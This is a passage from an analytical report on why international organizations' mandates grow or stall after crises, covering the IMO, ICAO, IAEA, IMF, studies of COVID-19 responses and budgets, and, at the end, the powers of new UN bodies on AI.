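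Wider surveillance also led to a complaint from the IMF's most powerful member, the United States, whose Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Fund of mission creep in April 2025. Most directors disagree, at least about climate. When they discussed an evaluation of the IMF's climate work in 2026, only "a few" asked whether it had crowded out the core mandate, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026). The United States can't undo the wider reading of Article IV alone, because its veto covers amendments and not ordinary Board decisions. But members can narrow surveillance through a Board decision, which is how they widened it. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) notes that, following the American criticism, a general review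 of surveillance was due before the IMF's annual meetings in October 2026.

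## Growth when silence counts as consent: the IMO after Torrey Canyon and 9/11

The IMO can give its members new duties unless enough of them object, whereas the IMF can widen what it examines but can seldom impose new duties. When the IMO was founded, it could only advise, and its name included the word "Consultative". The Torrey Canyon oil spill led to much of its present work, and a new way of amending treaties, which counts silence as consent, let it act faster.

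### A wreck on the high seas

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon, carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil to Wales, ran onto a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. Oil reached the coasts of Britain and France.

The Torrey Canyon was wrecked on a reef about 12 miles off the British coast, which in 1967 was on the high seas. As a rule, only the country where a ship is registered, called the flag state, has authority over it there. The Torrey Canyon's flag state was Liberia. When salvage failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. According to Emanuelli's *The Right of Intervention of Coastal States on the High Seas*, Britain's Chamber of Shipping called the bombing a very dangerous precedent, and France said that it had made the pollution of the French coast worse. Britain claimed a right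 of self-protection but knew that the law was unclear.

Britain therefore took the problem to the IMO, whose Council held an extraordinary meeting on 4 May, less than seven weeks after the wreck. The Council set up the Legal Committee and asked it how far a threatened state could act outside its own waters, even against the interests of the shipowner and the flag state.

The committee's draft became the Intervention Convention, which a conference in Brussels adopted in November 1969. It lets a coastal state that faces grave and imminent danger from oil after an accident take whatever measures are necessary, anywhere on the high seas. The state must first consult the flag state and notify the owners, and its measures must be proportionate to the threat. A state whose measures go beyond what is necessary owes compensation. Emanuelli doubted that these limits would restrain anyone, because a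 state can skip the consultation in cases of extreme urgency, and anyone who claims compensation must prove their case. The convention took effect in May 1975, and a 1973 protocol extended it to chemicals and other substances, according to IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*.

Some governments believed they already had this right, and Australia said so when it joined. Either way, the convention gave power to coastal states and almost none to the IMO, though the IMO did gain a new subject to work on.

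### Compensation and routine pollution

The spill also raised the question of who should pay for the damage. A second 1969 convention, on civil liability, made tanker owners liable for oil damage up to a limit, without proof of fault, and required insurance. A 1971 convention added a fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, to pay victims when the owner's share is not enough. The IMO credits the two treaties with making compensation much simpler and quicker.

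Ships put more oil into the sea during routine work, such as washing out their cargo tanks, than through accidents. The IMO's members dealt with both in MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships that they adopted in 1973, which also covers chemicals, sewage and garbage. The functional explanation of mandate growth therefore fits only part of the response to the Torrey Canyon. The Intervention Convention closed the gap that the wreck had exposed, but MARPOL went well beyond it. Public alarm about the wreck had given members a reason to take up the larger problem of routine pollution.

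States were slow to ratify MARPOL. It still had too few ratifications to take effect in February 1978, when a conference absorbed it into a protocol with stricter rules for tankers. A month later another Liberian tanker, the Amoco Cadiz, spilled its whole cargo of about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil off Brittany. The combined treaty took effect only in October 1983, more than 16 years after the Torrey Canyon spill.

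The IMO's charter also lagged behind its work. Amendments in 1975 gave the Legal Committee and a new Marine Environment Protection Committee the same status as the safety committee. They also removed "Consultative" from the organization's name, effective in 1982, because, according to the IMO, members thought the word suggested that the organization could only talk.

### How tacit acceptance works

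Ratification was an even bigger obstacle for amendments. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, goes back to the Titanic disaster. Members amended its 1960 version six times between 1966 and 1973. Each amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and none of the six got it, according to IMO's *Conventions*. A government with no objection to a rule could still hold it up by failing to reply. Members eventually put the amendments into a new convention, adopted in 1974. It took effect on 25 May 1980, 14 years after they had agreed the 1966 changes, according to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*.

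From 1972 the IMO's new treaties put the burden on objectors instead. Under MARPOL, as the IMO explains, an amendment now normally goes through these steps:

1. The environment committee approves a draft, and the IMO circulates it to governments.
2. At a later session the parties adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Abstentions don't count.
3. Governments have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
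4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that did not object.

At the session that ended on 1 May 2026, for example, the committee adopted an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, from Portugal to Greenland. It enters into force 16 months later, on 1 September 2027. From 2028, ships in the area will have to burn fuel with no more than 0.10 percent sulphur, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

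Under tacit acceptance, enough objections stop a rule for every state, whereas a state that opts out of the WHO's health regulations exempts only itself. Objections are weighed partly by shipping tonnage, which gives countries with large ship registers more influence. The procedure covers only the technical parts of a treaty. Changes to the basic articles of SOLAS and to the IMO's own charter still need explicit acceptance.

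Tacit acceptance is arguably the IMO's most important gain in power. Members introduced it to clear a backlog rather than to respond to a particular disaster, but it let them make rules binding much faster after later disasters.

### Port security after September 11

In December 2002, fifteen months after the September 11 attacks, governments at the IMO adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code and made it compulsory through amendments to SOLAS. It took effect in July 2004. The attackers had used aircraft, so governments were responding more to fear of what terrorists might do next than to a past failure at sea. The fear had some basis, since suicide bombers in a boat had blown a hole in the French tanker Limburg off Yemen two months before the conference.

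The code applies to passenger ships, to cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more on international voyages, and to the port facilities that serve them. Each ship and port facility needs an assessment of its weak points, a security plan and an officer responsible for carrying it out. Governments set one of three alert levels, and the plans specify what crews and ports must do at each.

The IMO does not check any of this itself. The flag state approves a ship's plan, inspects the ship and issues a certificate, or authorizes a private company to do much of this work. The government of the port approves the port's plan. Inspectors in foreign ports can examine a ship's certificate and delay the ship or turn it away. ICAO responded to the same attacks by sending its own auditors.

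The IMO's members also responded by adopting protocols in 2005 to a treaty on violence at sea. Under the protocols, a state can seek to board another party's ship if it reasonably suspects a terrorist offence. They bind only the states that join them, so a government that disliked them could stay out. They did not take effect until 2010, whereas the security code had taken effect within 19 months. The procedure may not explain the whole difference, because boarding a foreign ship is more intrusive than asking for its certificate.

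### Broad rules, weak checks

The IMO can make rules for almost the whole world fleet, but it has no power to enforce them. A flag state must ensure that its ships comply, and it decides the penalty for an offence in international waters. Some flag states have little incentive to be strict, because they earn fees from foreign shipowners who could register elsewhere. Port states partly make up for this, because under SOLAS their inspectors can keep a ship in port until it is fit to sail.

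The IMO's first real check on governments covered crew training. Since February 1997 states have had to report to the IMO on how they train, examine and certify seafarers, and its safety committee judges whether they meet the rules. Audits of member states, modelled on ICAO's, were voluntary at first and became compulsory on 1 January 2016, nearly 17 years after ICAO's did. Amendments to several of the main treaties require the audits, which gives them a firmer legal basis than an assembly resolution would. The IMO audits each state about every seven years. The auditors examine how well the government administers the treaties and leave ship inspections to others.

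#### Whether the rules reduced oil spills

Large oil spills, those of more than 700 tonnes, fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, although ships were carrying more oil by then. These counts come from ITOPF, a body that tanker owners finance to advise on spills.

MARPOL probably accounts for some of the decline, but the count fell most steeply around 1980, before the treaty was in force and while high prices were shrinking the oil trade. Shipyards were already building some tankers to the 1978 standards, which may explain part of the early fall. Satellite navigation and the growing cost of liability helped later. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, the United States passed a law requiring double hulls on tankers that used its ports. The IMO adopted its own double-hull rule in 1992, and tacit acceptance brought it into force in 16 months. It is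 hard to separate the IMO's contribution to the later improvement from that of American law.

Counts of accidental spills also leave out tank washing, which MARPOL was largely meant to stop, so they may understate what the treaty achieved.

### The fight over the net-zero framework

In April 2025 the environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a set of amendments to MARPOL's annex on air pollution. Each year, ships of more than 5,000 gross tons would have to cut the greenhouse gases they emit per unit of energy, counting emissions from both producing and using the fuel. A ship that missed its targets would have to obtain surplus credits or pay into a central fund, which would reward the cleanest ships and help developing countries. The United States was absent when the committee approved the text, and many states abstained, according to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of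 the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association.

Members met again from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. On the second day, the United States asked the committee to use explicit rather than tacit acceptance. It called the usual procedure a way to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal", according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. Saudi Arabia agreed. Most speakers wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and Brazil's delegate objected that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work".

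The air pollution annex has 108 parties. Under tacit acceptance, 36 of them would have had to object to stop the framework, or fewer if they held half of the world's tonnage. Under explicit acceptance, 72 would have had to accept it in writing, so 37 could have blocked it by doing nothing. The text set fixed dates, with monitoring to begin on 1 January 2028. BIMCO feared that under explicit acceptance, the slower procedure, some duties might fall due before they came into force.

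On 17 October the committee voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, without voting on the framework itself. BIMCO attributes the motion to Saudi Arabia, while The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year* says the secretariat suggested the vote. Adjourning required a simple majority, whereas adopting the framework would have required two thirds. Some of the 57 may have supported the framework and wanted more time, but its backers could not have been confident of winning.

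Tacit acceptance starts only after members adopt a rule, so the procedure itself did not fail in October 2025. Its strength helps explain why opponents fought so hard to prevent adoption. The United States could have exempted its own ships by objecting, but foreign ships carry most of its trade, and it argued that consumers would bear the cost. To avoid that cost, it had to stop the rule for everyone. The Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026).

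Opponents also made the legal argument that a scheme for collecting money goes beyond MARPOL's purpose. The IMO's lawyers had advised that the convention could include one if the parties so decided. That seems right, since the parties can amend their own treaty, but it doesn't settle whether they should. Several of the IMO's first members had joined on the understanding that it would stay out of commercial matters, and a worldwide price on emissions comes closer to those than anything else it has attempted.

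In March 2026 the United States called on the IMO to drop the framework. At its spring session, the committee kept the framework as the basis for talks but let governments propose changes. Researchers at University College London counted 59 states in favour of building on the approved text and 51 that wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Supporters had gained ground since October but were still well short of two thirds. Liberia and Panama, which have two of the largest ship registers, sided with the United States in pressing for alternatives, so the tonnage test could threaten the framework even after adoption.

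A working group in late November ended without an agreed text, and some delegations still opposed including compulsory payments in the annex. The IMO then reassigned 4 December from a vote to further negotiation, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that by 3 December governments were heading towards another year of talks, which would reopen the fuel targets and parts of the pricing scheme and move the expected start from 2027 to 2029. That outcome still needed the committee's approval the next day.

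Governments adopted the port security code fifteen months after the 9/11 attacks. Climate change has produced no comparable single shock for shipping, which fits the view that mandates grow when an event gets governments' attention. But the United States wanted the security code and opposes the climate framework, which would also cost shipowners far more, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the shock.

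Many shipping companies would still prefer one global rule to different regional ones, and the European Union already has its own standard for marine fuel. BIMCO considers it essential that tacit acceptance also apply to any revised framework. The committee never voted on the American request, so it set no precedent against tacit acceptance.

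## Crises that changed little, and how common they are

The IMO's net-zero framework stalled without a sudden shock behind it, but members of other organizations have refused to grant much new authority even after terrible shocks. These cases are easy to overlook, and leaving them out overstates how often crises expand mandates.

The IAEA, ICAO, the WHO, the IMF and the IMO attract students of mandate growth because their mandates grew. Anyone who starts from an expansion and looks back will usually find a crisis, since crises are frequent and reformers like to cite them. Researchers call this selecting on the outcome. It confuses two probabilities:

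$$P(\text{crisis} \mid \text{growth}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{growth} \mid \text{crisis})$$

The share of expansions that followed a crisis is different from the share of crises that led to an expansion. The second share matters more to anyone counting on the next crisis to enlarge a mandate. Suppose that a group of organizations goes through 100 crises, that ten of these lead to a larger mandate, and that two more mandates grow in quiet times. A historian who studies the twelve expansions will find that 83 percent of them followed a crisis, even though 90 percent of the crises did not lead to an expansion.

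Even the ten percent figure would mean little on its own, because mandates sometimes grow without a crisis, as ICAO's did with the safety audits of 1998. A fair test would compare growth after crises with growth in ordinary years. Memory also biases the count, because people remember the Torrey Canyon oil spill partly for the treaties that followed, while a disaster that governments did little about may not be counted as a crisis.

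The IMF's members twice rejected a proposed power around the time of a financial crisis. Other organizations have also been refused new powers, in some cases after many people had died.

### ICAO and the states that sheltered hijackers

Hijackings worldwide rose from 35 in 1968 to 87 in 1969. Treaties adopted at The Hague in 1970 and Montreal in 1971 obliged governments to extradite hijackers and saboteurs or submit their cases for prosecution. But the treaties set no penalty for a government that ignored them. The obvious penalty was a boycott, and before the Hague conference the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had called for one that included refusing landing rights.

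The United States and Canada drafted a convention with a procedure for finding a state in default and agreeing on joint action against it. *Concerted Action Against States Found in Default of their International Obligations* (1973), a history of the negotiations, describes how the attempt failed. At ICAO's 1971 Assembly in Vienna, the legal commission effectively shelved the subject by voting 28 to 24, with 11 abstentions, to move it to another part of the Legal Committee's programme. The Soviet bloc, most of the Arab governments present, France and much of French-speaking Africa voted to shelve it.

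On 30 May 1972 three gunmen killed 26 people at Lod airport in Israel. Twenty days later ICAO's Council ordered work on a convention to resume. The Soviet Union, Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia cast the only votes against an accompanying American proposal for strict security measures, according to the JTA news agency's report *ICAO Acting on Sanctions Against Nations Harboring Air Pirates*. The Council later voted 17 to one to call a diplomatic conference. Egypt cast the opposing vote, and France and the Soviet Union were among eight members that abstained, according to JTA's *U.S. Hails ICAO for Adopting Proposal to Combat Skyjacking*.

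The massacre put sanctions back on the agenda within three weeks, much as punctuated equilibrium theory would predict, but it did not persuade enough governments to accept them. In January 1973 a committee of 58 states agreed that ICAO might recommend action against an offending country but ruled out investigations and joint action, according to JTA's *U.S. Disappointed with ICAO for Rejecting Air Terror Resolution* (1973). The committee's decision removed the core of the American plan seven months before the conference met.

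Delegates met in Rome from 28 August to 21 September 1973 for both an extraordinary Assembly and the conference. On 10 August Israel had intercepted a Lebanese airliner that it believed was carrying terrorist leaders. The Assembly voted to condemn Israel, amid so much shouting that the chairman called a coffee break, according to JTA's *Israeli Delegate to ICAO Hooted and Jeered by Arab Delegates*. The sanctions talks also went slowly. ICAO's list of conference papers includes one from 13 September, more than two weeks into the meetings, entitled "Questions of Principle not yet Examined".

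Britain and Switzerland proposed amending the Chicago Convention so that members would deny overflight to the airlines of any state that did not act in line with the Hague and Montreal treaties. An amendment needs two thirds of the Assembly's votes. A minister later told the House of Lords that this one lost by 39 to 25, with 18 abstentions (Hansard, 1978). Opponents argued that only the UN Security Council could authorize collective sanctions. They also asked how a state could appeal, what would happen to airlines owned by several countries, and how anyone could punish a state that had no airline.

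The legal objection had some basis, since the UN Charter lists the interruption of air communications among the measures the Security Council may order. But the Chicago Convention already requires members to bar an airline from their airspace if it defies a final ruling in a dispute between states, so the idea of an air boycott wasn't new to ICAO. Drafters could probably have answered the practical questions too, if governments had wanted them to.

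Many governments opposed strict international rules on political violence by non-state groups. Zoller (2018) explains in *Criminalizing Insurgents* that most newly independent states had recent liberation struggles of their own and refused to treat all such violence as illegitimate. They accepted only texts loose enough to leave room for these groups. Western governments were also divided. *Briefing Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Stevenson) to Acting Secretary of State* reported that France and West Germany opposed an American sanctions proposal because of their relations with the Near East.

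The meetings produced a resolution but no amendment, convention or protocol. Members adopted the resolution in an unrecorded vote, and ICAO's *Resolution Concerning Unlawful Interference With Civil Aviation* (1973) describes the majority as overwhelming. Annex 17 made aviation security a permanent part of ICAO's work the following year, but it does not punish governments for sheltering a hijacker.

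The governments that wanted sanctions also had alternatives. By the time of the Rome meetings, the United States had started screening all airline passengers and had reached an agreement with Cuba on the treatment of hijackers. In 1978 the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Bonn, agreed to stop flights to countries that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers, the kind of sanction that had failed to win approval in ICAO. Enforcement within ICAO remains unresolved. *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security* (Aquilina, 2024) is about what the organization would still need to make members comply with its standards.

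### Chernobyl and a treaty without inspectors

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments downwind lost time they could have used to keep cattle indoors and test milk.

IAEA members adopted two conventions five months after the Chernobyl accident. The first requires a state to promptly notify the IAEA, and any country that may be affected, of a nuclear accident whose radioactive release could affect safety in another country. The second sets out how states can request and offer help. Negotiators worked fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Governments had not been willing to make treaties on these subjects after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in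 1979. Chernobyl made them willing, so it did more than speed up an agreement that was about to happen anyway.

The conventions covered what governments owe each other after an accident. Preventing accidents would have required somebody to check reactors. The IAEA's founding statute lets it write safety standards, but it can apply them only to its own operations, to projects it assists and to states that ask. Since the early 1980s it had also sent expert teams to review how power stations operated when host governments invited them. After Chernobyl, some governments and specialists wanted binding safety standards, and a few wanted international inspectors to enforce them. But governments with large nuclear industries, in both East and West, insisted that each state was responsible for the safety of its own plants.

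They held to this throughout the talks on the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which followed a conference in 1991 and ended in 1994. By then Western governments were worried about ageing Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe. The convention contains general principles and covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party reports on its own plants, and the other parties question it at a meeting every three years. The discussions are confidential, and nobody visits the plants. Still, the parties now have a duty to report, which they didn't have before.

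The IAEA had the same secretariat, mostly the same members and the same director general, Hans Blix, at the time of Chernobyl in 1986 and of the discovery in Iraq in 1991. Chernobyl did far more physical harm than Iraq's unfinished bomb. But the inspection powers that followed the discovery in Iraq applied mainly to states that had already promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers could choose what to accept. Safety inspections after Chernobyl would have most affected the countries with the most reactors, led by the United States, France and the Soviet Union.

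### Fukushima and two failed reforms

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan was a rich country with an experienced nuclear industry, so Western governments could not blame the accident on Soviet design or secrecy.

In June the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that its experts review one in ten of the world's reactors over three years. The action plan that members adopted in September instead "strongly encouraged" governments to host reviews voluntarily. Some members, including the United States, China and India, wanted national authorities to stay in charge, while others, including Germany and Switzerland, found the plan too weak. The number of voluntary reviews did increase, but a government that doubts the safety of its plants can still choose not to request one.

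Switzerland tried a different approach in 2013 and proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The amendment would have required designers of new plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination beyond the site. Operators of existing plants would have had to use the same aim when choosing improvements, which could have meant expensive changes to old reactors.

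In 2014 the parties agreed to put the amendment to a diplomatic conference, but they could not reach consensus on it. The United States led the opposition, arguing that ratification would take years and would leave some states bound by the new text and others by the old one. The objection was fair, because an amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only for those that have. It also suited the United States, which had about a hundred ageing reactors.

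The conference met on 9 February 2015 and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety the same day. The declaration includes much of the Swiss aim as a principle but is not legally binding. Parties agreed to report on how they apply it, which gave them something more specific to ask about at the existing review meetings.

In July 2014 the European Union had put a similar aim into binding law and required its members to take part in reviews of particular safety topics at least every six years. The accident therefore expanded one organization's safety role much more than another's. EU governments already shared a nuclear treaty and a court, and were used to accepting shared laws. Some had also decided to give up nuclear power and had little to lose from strict rules.

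### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. An American company, Union Carbide, owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. The disaster did not lead to a global body with the right to inspect dangerous chemical plants, which suggests that the number of deaths alone does not determine how far mandates grow.

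No government seems to have put such a proposal to a vote. The closest alternative was a United Nations code of conduct for multinational companies, which diplomats had been negotiating since the 1970s. Developing countries wanted the code to impose firm duties on the companies, while the United States and other countries where the companies were based wanted a voluntary text that also protected investors. The talks ended in the early 1990s without a code, and even a successful one would not have created inspectors.

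Governments and companies elsewhere did a good deal. In 1986 the United States passed a law that gave communities the right to know which hazardous chemicals local plants held. The chemical industry spread a voluntary safety programme begun in Canada. The UN Environment Programme started a scheme to help towns near hazardous plants plan for emergencies. In 1993 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted Convention 174 on major industrial accidents. It requires employers to identify dangerous sites and write safety reports, and national authorities to inspect them. Only around twenty of the organization's 187 members have ratified it.

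The gas from Bhopal crossed no border, so other governments could treat the disaster as a problem between India and an American company. India's government took over the victims' claims and settled them for $470 million in 1989. By contrast, a warehouse fire near Basel in 1986 sent chemicals down the Rhine through several countries, and European governments later agreed on a treaty covering industrial accidents with cross-border effects.

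The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets international inspectors visit civilian factories that make large amounts of phosgene, an ingredient of the gas that escaped at Bhopal. They can check that nobody is diverting it to military use, but they have no mandate to check whether the storage tanks are safe. The IAEA's powers are divided in much the same way.

### Seventy-five organizations in the first wave of COVID-19

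These four refusals show that a serious crisis does not always enlarge a mandate. To estimate how often it does, researchers need to select organizations without regard to whether their mandates grew. In *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, Debre and Dijkstra (2021) took a standard list of politically important organizations and recorded what 75 of them did between March and June 2020. They searched the organizations' websites for new tasks and new instruments, such as funds or databases, and scored each organization from zero to five.

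| Response | Organizations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or statements only | 22 | The International Whaling Commission did not respond |
| Existing tasks and instruments | 35 | The Universal Postal Union shared analysis and good practice |
| New tasks or instruments | 18 | The OSCE, a European security body, began giving humanitarian aid |

Only 18 organizations, fewer than a quarter, expanded in a crisis that affected nearly every country and every field of policy. A historian who studied only those 18 would think expansion was much more common than it was.

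Debre and Dijkstra then tested which features went with a stronger response, using an ordered logit model, a regression for outcomes that come in ranked levels. The size of the secretariat stood out. They report that an organization with ten times the staff was 1.6 times as likely to respond at all. In a model of this kind the figure strictly describes odds, so an organization that otherwise had an even chance of responding would have a chance of

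$$\frac{1.6}{1 + 1.6} \approx 62\%$$

Much larger organizations expanded only moderately more than smaller ones. Organizations with broad purposes, such as the EU, also expanded more than those with a single task. The number of early COVID-19 cases among members was more weakly associated with expansion. Working in health, trade or border control made no significant difference, and neither did having both the United States and China as members.

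The overall measures of formal authority, meaning how much power members had pooled or delegated, had no significant effect. A right to propose policy seemed to help, but only at a looser statistical threshold than researchers normally use. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that in an emergency members may not be able to meet, which leaves the staff to act. This supports theories that emphasize secretariats' freedom to act. It fits functional demand less well, since under that theory organizations in the worst-affected fields should have gained the most.

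The staff finding may partly reflect better publicity, because a large secretariat can also maintain a better website. The study also measures early activity, much of which may not have lasted. It counts the IMF as having expanded because it created a new short-term credit line, and the WHO because it helped to manage medical supply chains. Neither is the same as a lasting increase in mandate. Debre and Dijkstra assume that the chance for change had largely passed by June 2020, but WHO members adopted their main reforms four years later. The study also has no count of new tasks in an ordinary spring, so it is unclear how many of the 18 organizations that expanded, out of 75, did so because of the pandemic.

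### What crises do to budgets

In *Good Crises Wasted*, Heerma van Voss and Lenz studied a much longer period but fewer organizations. They followed the annual budgets and staff numbers of three global bodies that manage risks, from their founding after the Second World War to 2020. They matched these figures to crises in each body's own field (health, finance or nuclear safety) and estimated how growth differed in each year after a crisis.

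After crises, core budgets and staff grew more slowly. The effect was largest three to five years later, when annual budget growth was one to two percentage points lower. Three years of growth at 1.5 points lower would leave a budget more than 4 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Heerma van Voss and Lenz also examined what rich countries paid the WHO between 1990 and 2020. Countries that suffered a severe epidemic increased their earmarked gifts sharply, but the increase faded after about two years. The researchers conclude that governments want solutions after a crisis but don't want to give organizations money their staff can spend freely.

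The finding matches much of what happened in individual cases. The IAEA's budgets hardly grew in the 1990s, although its inspection duties did, and ICAO had to pay for its first security audits largely from donations. Functional demand does not easily explain the finding, because governments that had just learned how much they needed an organization should have been more willing to fund it. The finding also goes against the idea that a crisis leaves a secretariat freer to act, since members may give it new duties while keeping tighter control of the money.

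With only three organizations, though, one unusual history could heavily influence the result. Financial crises also leave the governments that pay the dues with less money. The researchers adjusted for economic conditions, but that influence is hard to remove completely. Budgets are also only one part of a mandate. The WHO could gain the power to declare emergencies in 2005 whether or not its core budget grew, so slower budget growth after crises does not mean that powers failed to grow.

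### What organizations hire people to do

An organization's staff can change its work by hiring different people, without a new treaty or a bigger budget. For the working paper *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) collected 630,500 job postings from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024. Liu sorted 3,106 of them by hand into subjects such as health, trade and environment, then trained a language model to sort the rest. If a posting covers three subjects, each counts for a third. Averaging these shares across an organization's postings shows how it divides its attention.

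Liu's argument is that senior officials move into a new subject when the organization's leading member cares about it, because they want that member's money and recognition. The leading member is the one with the largest economy. Liu judged its priorities mainly by whether its speeches to the UN General Assembly mentioned the subject more often. The test compares changes over time:

$$\text{effect} = \text{change in exposed organizations} - \text{change in unaffected organizations}$$

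The unaffected group contains bodies with little reason to take up the subject, such as an African bureau for animal health. Subtracting their change from that of the affected group removes trends that would have happened anyway, as long as both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

Around the Paris climate talks of 2015, the share of work on climate and the environment rose by about 14 percentage points in organizations that had not specialized in it but whose leading member gave it more attention. It did not rise significantly in the others. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the combined share of work on telecommunications and artificial intelligence rose by 23.7 points in organizations whose leading member had made these subjects a higher priority, but did not rise significantly elsewhere.

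Liu also tested the reverse, using Donald Trump's election in November 2016, which lowered the priority of climate change for the United States while the problem itself remained. In development organizations where the United States had the largest economy, the share of climate work fell by about 26 points over the following year. Across all organizations where it had the largest economy, the share fell by 8.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The evidence for contraction therefore comes from development organizations and probably should not be applied to the IAEA or ICAO.

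Liu compared the postings with records of earmarked contributions to 90 organizations to see whether members had simply paid for the new work. More climate funding did not predict more climate work the next year. Interviews with 14 staff members also suggested that funding did not explain the change. Senior officials anticipated what the leading member wanted and often went further than it liked. In 2023 an American official told the IMF that it "should not be experts on climate issues", although his own government supported climate action.

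This combines two of the main explanations. Staff take the initiative, as Barnett and Finnemore would expect, but mostly where a powerful state is likely to approve. It is also evidence against any simple version of the functional demand explanation, because organizations facing the same problem responded differently depending on who led them.

The artificial intelligence result is weaker than the climate one. Liu treated the United States, China and Indonesia as not having raised the priority of international AI governance, even though their speeches mentioned AI, because they did not favour general multilateral cooperation. This is defensible, but it moves every organization those countries lead into the comparison group. Few postings dealt with AI itself, so most of the increase must have been in telecommunications. Several of the organizations that expanded were European, and the EU was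 writing its own AI law at the time. Liu found that leaving out the European Commission did not change the result, which only partly addresses this concern.

The postings also can't show whether an organization's formal mandate grew. An organization can hire climate economists and let them go when their contracts end, without any change in its powers over members. And neither the Paris talks nor the release of ChatGPT was a crisis like Chernobyl, so the study shows how organizations respond when a subject becomes prominent, not how they respond to crises in particular.

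### What separates growth from stagnation

The number of deaths in a crisis predicts very little about how much an organization's mandate will grow. SARS killed fewer than 1,000 people and led to new health regulations for almost the whole world, while Bhopal killed several thousand and led to a convention that most countries never joined. The position of the strongest member and the distribution of the burden are better predictors.

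| Proposal | United States | Main burden on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider nuclear inspections after Iraq | For | States without nuclear weapons | Adopted, but each state could decline |
| Air boycotts, 1973 | For | States that sheltered hijackers | Rejected |
| Security audits after September 11 | For | Every member, though lightly | Adopted for all |
| IMF bankruptcy procedure, 2003 | Against | Private creditors | Dropped |
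| Programme of reactor reviews, 2011 | Against | States with reactors | Voluntary reviews |
| Binding reactor safety aim, 2015 | Against | States with older reactors | Non-binding declaration |

American opposition was enough to stop or weaken a proposal in each of these cases, though a proposal could still fall short with American support, as happened in 1973. These cases were not chosen at random; they are well known, and the United States has lost other arguments. For example, it could not stop the 2024 WHO amendments from binding most states. Still, Liu's much larger sample also suggests that the leading member's wishes matter a great deal.

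The boycott plan failed because it would have forced many governments to take sides in other people's conflicts. A proposal that singles out offenders requires members to agree on who the offenders are. Security audits needed much less agreement of this kind because they involved no accusations and tested duties that every member already had.

How much a crisis changes an organization's mandate also depends on whether the harm crosses borders and whether other states can protect themselves without the organization. A government can refuse to let an unsafe foreign airliner land, and that threat gave ICAO's audits some force. Because governments can't keep out fallout, international checks on reactors are more valuable to them, but they have less leverage to obtain those checks. After Chernobyl they obtained early warning and offers of help, which required little of the reactor states. After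 Bhopal most governments had nothing to fear from India's plants and could regulate their own.

A prepared draft makes adoption faster once governments are willing. The guidelines of 1984 and 1985 sped up the conventions adopted after Chernobyl. But the drafts for an air boycott were under consideration for three years, which only gave opponents more time to organize. The Swiss amendment also faced a harder approval rule. It would have needed ratification by three quarters of the parties, whereas ICAO's Assembly could order a security audit programme by resolution.

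Staff capacity probably affects what an organization does in the first months after a crisis more than it affects what becomes law. Debre and Dijkstra found that large secretariats started more new work in 2020. The IAEA also had a capable secretariat after Fukushima, and its director general asked for a specific programme of reviews, but the governments with the most reactors refused.

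## International AI bodies and what the incidents of 2026 changed

After Fukushima, the governments with the most reactors kept international reviews voluntary. The United States and China hold a similar position in AI, because most developers of the most capable models are based there. International AI bodies are much younger and weaker than the IAEA was in 2011. The main ones are a UN panel of scientists, an annual UN conference, and a network of national institutes. None of them can inspect a company or compel a government to do anything.

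### What the existing bodies may do

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. The founding text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), excludes military uses of AI from the work of both.

The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarize and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one report a year, and may add shorter briefs when they see a need. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can tell governments that safeguards are failing but not which law to pass. The resolution does not let them demand information from a company or a state.

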